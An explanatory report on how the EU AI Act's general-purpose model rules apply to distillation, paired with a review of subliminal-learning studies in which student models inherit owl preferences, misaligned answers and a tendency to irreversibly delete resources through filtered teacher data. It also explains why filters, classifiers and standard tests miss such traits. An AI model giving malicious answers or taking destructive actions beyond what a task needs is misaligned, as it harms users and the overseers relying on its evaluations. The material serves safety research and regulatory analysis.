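# EU general-purpose AI rules and traits inherited through distillation and synthetic data

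## How models are trained on other models' outputs, and which EU rules apply to them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training. During training, the program repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. People wrote nearly all of the text used to train early models. Developers now also use text written by other models, because a strong model can produce clean, on-topic text much faster and more cheaply than human writers can.

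A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its habits as well as its skills, and experiments show that this can happen even when the training text looks unrelated to the habit. The European Union regulates the companies that release such models, mainly through Chapter V of its AI Act. Those rules concern documentation, training data, computing power and risk, and it is not obvious how far they apply to habits that one model picks up from another.

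### Teachers and students

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The largest commercial models do this well but cost too much for the shop's volume of chats. So its engineers send 50,000 typical questions to a large model, save the replies, and train a small model on the pairs. Each training step adjusts the small model so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the next token in the large model's reply. After enough steps, the small model answers these questions much as the large one would, at a fraction of the running cost.

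In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Engineers can train the student more effectively with each reply if they can see the probability the teacher gave to every candidate token, not only the one it chose. But the text alone is enough, and anyone with a paid account can collect it.

The 50,000 replies are also synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model generated. Synthetic data is a broader term than distillation. A developer who doesn't want to copy a model might have it rewrite encyclopedia articles in simpler language or invent arithmetic exercises. That model still counts as a teacher here, because another model learns from its outputs. The boundary between the two terms is vague, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain whom Chapter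 V covers, use both without defining either.

The shop also has to choose what its student will be before the lessons begin:

- It can start from the teacher's own weights, if the teacher's developer has published them, and train that copy further on selected replies.
- It can download a small open model from some other company and train that on the teacher's replies.
- It can start from scratch, with random weights, and mix the teacher's replies into a much larger body of text. A furniture shop would hardly do this, but an AI company might.

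The choice has legal consequences because much of the Guidelines depends on which model counts as the original. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and treats any later work on it by the same provider as part of the same model. A different company that changes the model may take on duties of its own, depending mainly on how much computation the change required. The Commission admits that techniques such as distillation make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model".

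In the shop example, if the student is built on the teacher's weights, the teacher is the original model, so the original model's paperwork already describes it. If the student is built on another company's model, that model is the original, and the teacher appears only as a source of data. A student trained from scratch has no original model, so its developer has all the duties that apply to a new model, provided the student is general enough to fall under Chapter V.

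### Which models count

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A system is a product, which in the shop's case consists of the chat window, the link to the order database, the filters, and the underlying model. Chapter V sets out the rules for general-purpose models.

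Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(6), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research from the whole Act. The Act therefore does not apply to a student model that exists only in a laboratory experiment.

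"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a stand-in: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that went into training. For some large language models built on the transformer, the usual design, the Guidelines offer a rule of thumb. It is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

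Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates the correction. One of the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Providers may instead estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

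If a model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text, the European Commission takes this as a sign that it is a general-purpose model. The example just worked out is slightly below that threshold. Another model in the same list has fewer than half as many parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it well above the threshold at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 FLOP level and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

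The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside Chapter V even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while an exceptionally capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall under it. The second case matters for distillation, which aims to get more ability out of less training.

If the furniture shop's student model has one billion parameters and the 50,000 question-and-answer pairs average 200 tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × 10^7, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP, for a single pass through them. That is less than a millionth of the threshold. Although compute is a fair proxy for how much a model has learned in total, it is a poor guide to whether a short training run has changed the model's behaviour.

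### Who the provider is, and what it owes

The duties fall on the provider. Under Article 3(3), this is the person or organisation that puts a general-purpose model on the market under its own name or trademark, paid or free, after building the model itself or commissioning someone else to build it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through an API (a connection by which other companies' software sends requests to the model), as a download, or inside a chatbot or phone app. They also include using the model internally where the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

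When a developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. The rules also cover companies outside the EU, which must normally appoint a representative inside it. But if such a company has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU and another company still builds the model into a product there, the second company counts as the model's provider.

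On a plain reading, none of this makes the teacher's developer a provider of the student model. The definition depends on who developed the student and who released it, and selling 50,000 answers to someone who trains a model on them does not amount to developing that model.

Article 53(1), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

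1. It must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to the authorities on request.
2. It must give companies that want to build the model into their products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
3. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their works.
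4. It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and basic information public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission's reason is that publishing the weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

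General-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones, carry more duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. By the rule of thumb, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches this level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A provider that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power matters for a distilled student because the student's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

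activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the wording of the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. The fourth duty is adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. When the Commission announced that it would start enforcing the rules, it named the risks it had in mind for the most advanced models: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). An inherited habit of deceiving users would fit that list more easily than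 an inherited fondness for a certain turn of phrase.

### What binds, and since when

Four texts matter, and they differ in legal force. The Act is binding law, but the Guidelines of 18 July 2025 are not, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. However, the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a company that ignores them is relying on winning in court later.

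Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to write the public training summary according to the AI Office's template, which is dated 24 July 2025.

The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

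A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does. It must show by other means that it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code. The Code's wording therefore matters more in practice than its voluntary status suggests.

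Providers have had to meet the Chapter V duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

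Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A student model's developer may therefore have to publish a summary of its training data well before the teacher's developer does. If a teacher was released in spring 2025 and its student in 2026, the student's summary is due on release, while the teacher may have no public summary until summer 2027.

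The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems but leaves the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55, and the three August dates, unchanged. In Chapter V it changes only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act, an option the Guidelines still describe. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

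A new Article 4a, outside Chapter V, is indirectly relevant to inherited traits. It allows providers of AI models to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. A developer that suspects its student model has learned a prejudice from its teacher could use such data to check, though the article does not require this check.

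Whether these rules cover inherited traits depends on three questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether anyone must know which models a student learned from. That depends on how precisely the technical documentation and training summary must identify synthetic data. The second is whether anyone must test the student for traits it may have inherited. The Act's explicit testing duties are in Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, whereas a trait is a tendency, which the Code calls a "propensity". The third is whether anyone is responsible if an inherited trait causes harm. The definition of a provider points to whoever released the student, but the Guidelines cover only the AI Act and do not address liability law.

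## The number-sequence experiments: what a student inherits from filtered data

The clearest evidence that a student model can inherit a habit from harmless-looking text comes from an experiment with lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues released it in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write thousands of number lists. They then trained a copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for a student acquiring a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to that trait.

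### The procedure

The original code is public, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran it on models that anyone can download. The steps are:

1. Give the teacher a trait. The simplest way is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation. Here it tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
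2. Have the teacher write unrelated data. The researchers show it a few numbers, such as 796, 689 and 494, and ask for up to ten more. They collect 30,000 replies.
3. Filter the replies. A rule discards everything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the lists that remain.
4. Fine-tune the student, which is a fresh copy of the model that served as the teacher. It trains on the number prompts and the teacher's lists, without the instruction about owls.
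5. Measure the trait. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings and count how often it names the owl.

A second student, the control, goes through the same training on lists that the same model generated without the owl instruction. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers to open questions like "What is your favourite tree?", as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a LessWrong post, points out.

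### What the students picked up

In GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the owl's share of answers rose from 12% to more than 60%, while control students showed no such rise. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect with other animals and with trees, and when they replaced the numbers with computer code or written-out reasoning. However, a preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not code, and Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts only 7 successes among 18 animals in the original results, with bull, dog and lion among the failures.

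In the harmful version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned GPT-4.1 teacher, which gave malicious answers to ordinary questions because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Their filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students of this teacher still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for control students. Live Science took the headline of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from one such answer. Hollinsworth, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI who had no part in the study, told Live Science he thought accidents of this kind were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

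OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so nobody can repeat those exactly. Later groups have worked with open-weight models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran both the harmless and the harmful versions on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Trait | Student | Original model or control | After training on the teacher's lists | Who measured it |
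|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names owls | GPT-4.1 nano | 12% | over 60% | Cloud and colleagues |
| Names owls | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 30.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Names Donald Trump | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06% | 78% | van der Weijden and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers | GPT-4.1 | under 1% | about 10% | Cloud and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 29.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Misaligned answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.6% | Liu and colleagues |

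Results varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation of the Qwen owl result is about 16 percentage points, so some runs produced students with a strong preference for owls and others had little effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, and these students named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Chess opening moves also transferred preferences, though less well than numbers.

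The training also had unintended effects. Qwen normally declines to name a favourite politician in 20–25% of cases, but it declined less often after training on lists from a teacher with a favourite politician. In the animal experiments, the share of its replies that were clean one-word answers fell from 99% to about half.

### Why teacher and student have to match

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly where teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, could also pass preferences to each other. So the effect seems to depend on a shared initialisation, the set of weights from which training starts, rather than on the two models having the same name.

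A theorem in the paper gives a reason. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights, and suppose teacher and student both start at θ₀. A small amount of training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights by Δθ_T. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any prompts whatsoever. To a first approximation that step is

Δθ_S ≈ c × F × Δθ_T

where c is a small positive number and F is a matrix that records how strongly each change in the weights affects the outputs on those prompts. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive the same relation for a simpler case. F can stretch or shrink the parts of a movement but cannot reverse any of them, and therefore

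Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's. Unless the dot product of the two steps is exactly zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher was trained to do, even if the prompts were unrelated to it.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and training on owls moved them by (3, 1). The model's responses to number prompts depend mostly on the second weight, so F multiplies the first part by 0.1 and the second by 2. The student's step is then proportional to (0.3, 2). The proportions are badly distorted, but the dot product with (3, 1) is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, which is positive, so training on numbers has still moved the student a little towards owls.

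This argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, so a training step that reduces those differences won't necessarily move the student towards the trait.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It describes one tiny training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in weights, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only by a sentence in its prompt. Explaining that case requires looking inside the models.

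### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Most of the digits in the teacher's lists are the ones any copy of the model would have written. In *Towards understanding subliminal learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the exceptions, which they call divergence tokens. These are places where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. An owl-loving teacher might write a 4, for example, where a cat-loving teacher would write a 7. When the researchers excluded these tokens from training, the effect largely disappeared. Rewording the number prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

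Bau Lab had proposed token entanglement as another source of the transfer. Raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing certain numbers. The effect also works in reverse, so telling Qwen that it loves a particular number makes it more likely to name the matching animal. Entanglement may contribute, but it can't fully explain the transfer, because Schrodi and colleagues still saw it after removing the entangled numbers from the data.

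The most complete explanation so far comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. While a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that one adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured how the owl-type instruction shifts the teacher on average:

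v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)]

where h stands for the activations. If this shift carries the trait, then deleting it should stop the transfer, and adding it should cause one. Both happened. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher while it was writing numbers, with the instruction still in place, the students acquired almost nothing. When they took away the instruction and added the vector instead, the lists transmitted the preference. Inside the trained students they found a closely aligned vector, and resetting it to its original value removed more than half of the inherited behaviour. That leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, as they acknowledge.

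The vector makes the model talk more about cats or owls. It also slightly changes unrelated outputs, such as digits, in ways that depend on that model's wiring. The filter removes the talk about animals but leaves the altered digits. A student with the same wiring can predict those digits better if it acquires the vector, and it then acquires the preference for the animal too. Training a differently wired student on the same digits does not lead it to the same vector.

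This explanation also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen. With four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector never changed the model's stated favourite, and no student inherited a preference for any of the four.

Liu and colleagues follow the signal through the training itself. For each list r that a teacher wrote in reply to a prompt p, they compute a preference gap:

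G(p, r) = log P(r | trait instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

A positive gap means that the model finds the list slightly more probable when told to love owls than it does, on average, under several neutral instructions. Lists from an owl-loving teacher must have an average gap of zero or more, because the average is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and these are never negative. The gap of a single list predicts very little, since its correlation with the push the list gave the student in one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. Training adds up these small effects, and after 200 steps on groups of lists sorted by gap, the correlation between a group's gap and the student's total drift towards the trait was around 0.8.

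Liu and colleagues used this to build a defence that penalises the student whenever it moves too far along the known direction. The penalty cut Qwen's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing its performance on the number task. But a developer can only apply it to a trait they already suspect.

### Where the effect is weak or missing

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole phenomenon is a by-product of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small add-on, whose size (its "rank") the engineer chooses. They found that the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the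 weights in three different models.

Feng's reply on LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), largely refutes this. Earlier groups had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng tuned it for each rank and supplied more data, Qwen acquired the preference at every rank, and also when all its weights were trained. Training all the weights took far more lists, up to a million. So "artifact" is too strong a word, at least for Qwen, though the method that trains fewer weights does transmit the trait from much less data.

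The reply does not undermine another finding by Nief and colleagues, which may matter more in practice. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. Under Qwen's own default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%. The inherited preference depended mostly on words that had been present throughout the training.

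Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. They don't know why the models differ. The evidence on Llama-3.1-8B is mixed. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences, while Liu and colleagues saw a preference for owls transfer in some runs but misaligned answers in hardly any.

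Shared initialisation is also not always the advantage that the theorem suggests. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes a test on five small models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The test used pairs of ordinary answers that a steered teacher had ranked, instead of number lists. Two of the five models were good at both teaching and learning the trait, and the rest were poor at both. If a common starting point were decisive, each teacher would have been best at teaching the student that started from the same model. Five models and one trait are thin evidence, but the post also makes a broader complaint that is hard to dismiss. Because many small choices can make the effect disappear, researchers may be drawn to the traits that happened to work.

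Traits usually transfer much more weakly between unrelated models. Liu and colleagues found weaker transfer than within the same model in every pairing they tried. Traits have reportedly crossed between model families, so using a different base model makes hidden inheritance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Agents that delete files

A fondness for owls is harmless, and Cloud and colleagues called the traits they tested simplistic. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a trait that would worry a company, a tendency to delete things when a milder action would do. The models in this study are agents, which act by calling software tools.

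The teacher was a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. It then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as logging test results, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned or used a destructive action. This left an average of 145 plans, about 1,600 words in all. The student, a fresh copy of Llama, was trained on these plans.

Dang and colleagues then gave the student ambiguous cases, such as an account that had violated the terms of service, along with tools for deleting, suspending, archiving or flagging. The student could investigate before acting, and its commands took effect in a simulated environment. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions in place of destructive ones.

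The student probably didn't just copy visible recklessness that the filter missed. The actions in its training plans were, if anything, slightly milder than those in the control's, so copying them would have made it more cautious.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler version of the test, where agents only stated what they would do, three students trained with the same recipe chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. The current version of the paper withdraws some earlier claims about how the effect varies with model size and setting. It also treats the result on a realistic command-line benchmark, 2 cases in 26, as too small to distinguish from noise. A teacher that deleted only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that conditional habit, although its own habit was weaker.

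### Hidden and visible inheritance

Most of what a student takes from its teacher is visible in the training data. Suppose the furniture shop's teacher opens every reply with an apology, refuses to compare prices with competitors, recommends cheaper sofas to customers with foreign names, and names its developer when asked what it is. A student trained on those 50,000 replies will tend to do the same, including naming the teacher's developer as its own. Because these behaviours appear in the text, a student can learn them whatever weights it started from.

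An engineer who reads a sample of the replies can find and delete the apologies and the false name. The bias about sofas is harder to find because no single reply shows it, but a count across customers would. Hidden inheritance is what may remain after this clean-up. It depends on how closely the two models are related, far more than inheritance of the other traits does.

Ordinary imitation and the inheritance of a hidden trait can be hard to tell apart within one dataset. The deletion-prone teacher wrote very short plans, usually with a single action, and students that learned this style committed to one action immediately. In the simpler test, even a control student, whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, chose destruction first in 16.4% of cases, against 1.2% for the original model. This effect came from ordinary imitation of a visible style, and it disappeared once the agents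 could investigate before acting. Dang and colleagues also trained a student whose teacher preferred reversible actions, and it chose such actions in 82.7% of cases where the task called for deletion. Their filter had removed only destructive actions, so the student could still copy the cautious ones, and they concede that this preference may also be ordinary imitation.

### How much data it takes, and who could notice

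Training on 10,000 short lists of numbers is enough to make Qwen favour a particular animal, and training on fewer than 150 short plans was enough to make an agent destructive. Both took far less computing than the AI Act's thresholds. Variety matters more than repetition. In Feng's experiments, forty passes over 10,000 lists had a weaker effect than two passes over 25,800.

The student needs even less data if it learns from the teacher's full probabilities and not only from its text. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting, where the trait is a single known steering vector and the student's only task is to recover it. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from 500 lists when it had the full probabilities, but was still well short of it after tens of thousands of lists when it had only the sampled numbers. Their explanation is that each sampled digit is a noisy indication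 of what the teacher tends to write, and long training amplifies the noise along with the signal. It is not known whether this holds for ordinary fine-tuning, but the result suggests that a company with full access to the teacher could pass on a trait with less data than one that buys the teacher's replies as text.

Reading the data does not reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. In the agent experiment, a second AI model checked the filtered plans for destructive intent and found it in one of 1,200. Removing that plan did not reduce the transfer. Dang and colleagues suspect that the signal may partly lie in the collection as a whole, where checking single examples would not find it. Filtering training data under a duty such as the one in the Code of Practice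 would therefore catch visible traits far more reliably than hidden ones.

Someone who already suspects a particular trait has a better chance of detecting it. With the right instruction and access to a copy of the model, they can compute the preference gap and see whether the data is skewed toward that trait. But no method yet predicts which traits a given training run will pass on, so they have to guess the trait first.

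Testing the student can reveal the trait if the test uses the right prompts and measurements. Dang and colleagues' destructive agent scored close to the original model on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and it nearly always obeyed explicit orders not to delete. Its destructive behavior appeared only when the instructions left room for choice. The wolf-loving student would have passed any test run under the wrong system prompt. Counting answers can also miss a developing trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never said "cat" for the first thousand training steps, while the probability it assigned to the word climbed steadily. A tester would have needed access to those probabilities to notice the change, because chatting with the model would not have revealed it.

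Dang and colleagues recommend testing the teacher as well as the student and treating a model's distillation history as part of its safety record. If testers know which model the teacher was and that it tends to delete files, they can check the student for the same tendency instead of guessing what to look for.

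## A company fine-tunes an open model on another model's outputs

Suppose the furniture shop, instead of training its own model, downloads a small general-purpose model whose weights Company A has published. The shop fine-tunes it on the 50,000 purchased replies from a large commercial model, the teacher. The assistant works well, so the shop uploads it to a public repository under its own name for other shops to use. If the assistant has also inherited an unwanted trait from the teacher, three companies contributed to it: A, the shop and the teacher's developer. Chapter V of the AI Act covers the trait only if one of them has a duty that extends to it.

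The company that fine-tuned the model seems to meet the definition of a provider in Article 3(3), because it changed a model and released the result under its own name. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company can also modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. The Act does not state how much change that takes, but the European Commission gives its answer in section 3.2 of the Guidelines.

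### The one-third rule

The European Commission starts from the position that most modifications should not create duties under Chapter V for the company making them. A downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes another company's model on its own account, becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites its Blue Guide, a manual on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type.

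Significance is hard to measure, so the Commission again uses training compute as a stand-in. A modifier counts as a provider if it spent more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. Under the rule of thumb for dense models, the number of parameters P cancels out:

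C_mod / C_orig = (6 × P × D_mod) / (6 × P × D_orig) = D_mod / D_orig

For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule makes the modifier a provider once it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. This treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it also sets a higher threshold for models trained on a lot of text. One small model on the Commission's list of examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a company could fine-tune it on 12 trillion more without becoming a provider.

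The Commission calls the criterion "indicative", which leaves some room for exceptions, though how much is unclear. On the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, the Guidelines expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold, but section 3.2 has no equivalent passage. The Commission is firmer in its published answers to common questions, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads both documents will probably treat one third as a strict cutoff.

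If the shop did cross the threshold, its duties would cover only its own modification. It would update the existing technical documentation to describe what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it had used. The disclosure rules determine how far that summary must identify the teacher. The shop could be obliged to test for inherited traits only if A's model were a systemic-risk model. In that case the Commission would presume that the shop's version also has high-impact capabilities, and the shop would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

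This assumes that the shop holds the weights. Many companies instead fine-tune through an API, where they upload the data and the model's developer runs the training and keeps the result on its own servers. The European Commission says in a footnote that whether the customer or the original provider is then the modifier should be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider is the modifier, the fine-tuned version is treated as a later stage of its own model's lifecycle, and its existing duties continue to apply. When Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for owls, they chose the data, but OpenAI ran the training and held the weights. Had that been a commercial release, control over the weights would have suggested that OpenAI was the modifier. With a downloaded model, the same factor suggests that the shop is the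 modifier, and the one-third rule then exempts it.

### How far the shop is from the line

Say that A's model has 8 billion parameters and that A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. The shop's 50,000 question-and-answer pairs come to 10 million tokens, and one pass through them takes

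6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. To reach it, the shop would need 5 trillion tokens, or 25 billion pairs.

The number-sequence experiments would also need about ten million tokens. Cloud and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists of up to ten short numbers. If a list and its prompt take about 100 tokens, one pass uses a million tokens and ten passes use ten million. The table applies the same arithmetic to other datasets that transmitted a trait, as if each had been used to train A's model.

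| Training data | Tokens in one pass (estimate) | Compute | How many times higher the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 filtered plans from the deletion-prone agent | 2,000 | about 10^14 FLOP | 2.5 billion |
| 10,000 number lists | 1 million | 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP | 5 million |
| The shop's 50,000 replies | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP | 500,000 |
| A million number lists, the most that Feng needed when training all the weights | 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 50,000 |

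The token counts are rough, and real training runs usually pass over the data several times, but no plausible correction would close gaps this large. LoRA widens them slightly because it needs somewhat less compute per token.

A may not have disclosed how much compute it used. If the shop cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The fixed threshold is lower than a third of the true figure for any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so the rule is stricter for a modifier that doesn't know the figure. This makes no practical difference to the shop, whose training run is still about 70,000 times too small to reach the threshold.

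The result is 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP whether the replies came from a well-behaved model, from Cloud and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4.1, or from the shop's own staff. It also doesn't depend on whether the teacher and A's model started from the same weights, the most important factor in hidden inheritance. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the weights, so the computation used to generate the replies doesn't count. For a systemic-risk model, that computation does count if the replies are not public, as does the computation used to generate any replies the modifier discarded. But at two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with 500 billion parameters would add only about 10^19 FLOP for ten million tokens, roughly 1/300,000 of the substitute threshold for systemic-risk models.

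Section 3.2 also doesn't address chains of modification. Suppose a second company fine-tunes the first company's assistant, and a third fine-tunes the result. Each uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute, and it is unclear whether the amounts should be added together. The last model could therefore inherit traits from three different teacher models without any of the three companies becoming a new provider.

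### Who answers for the new habit

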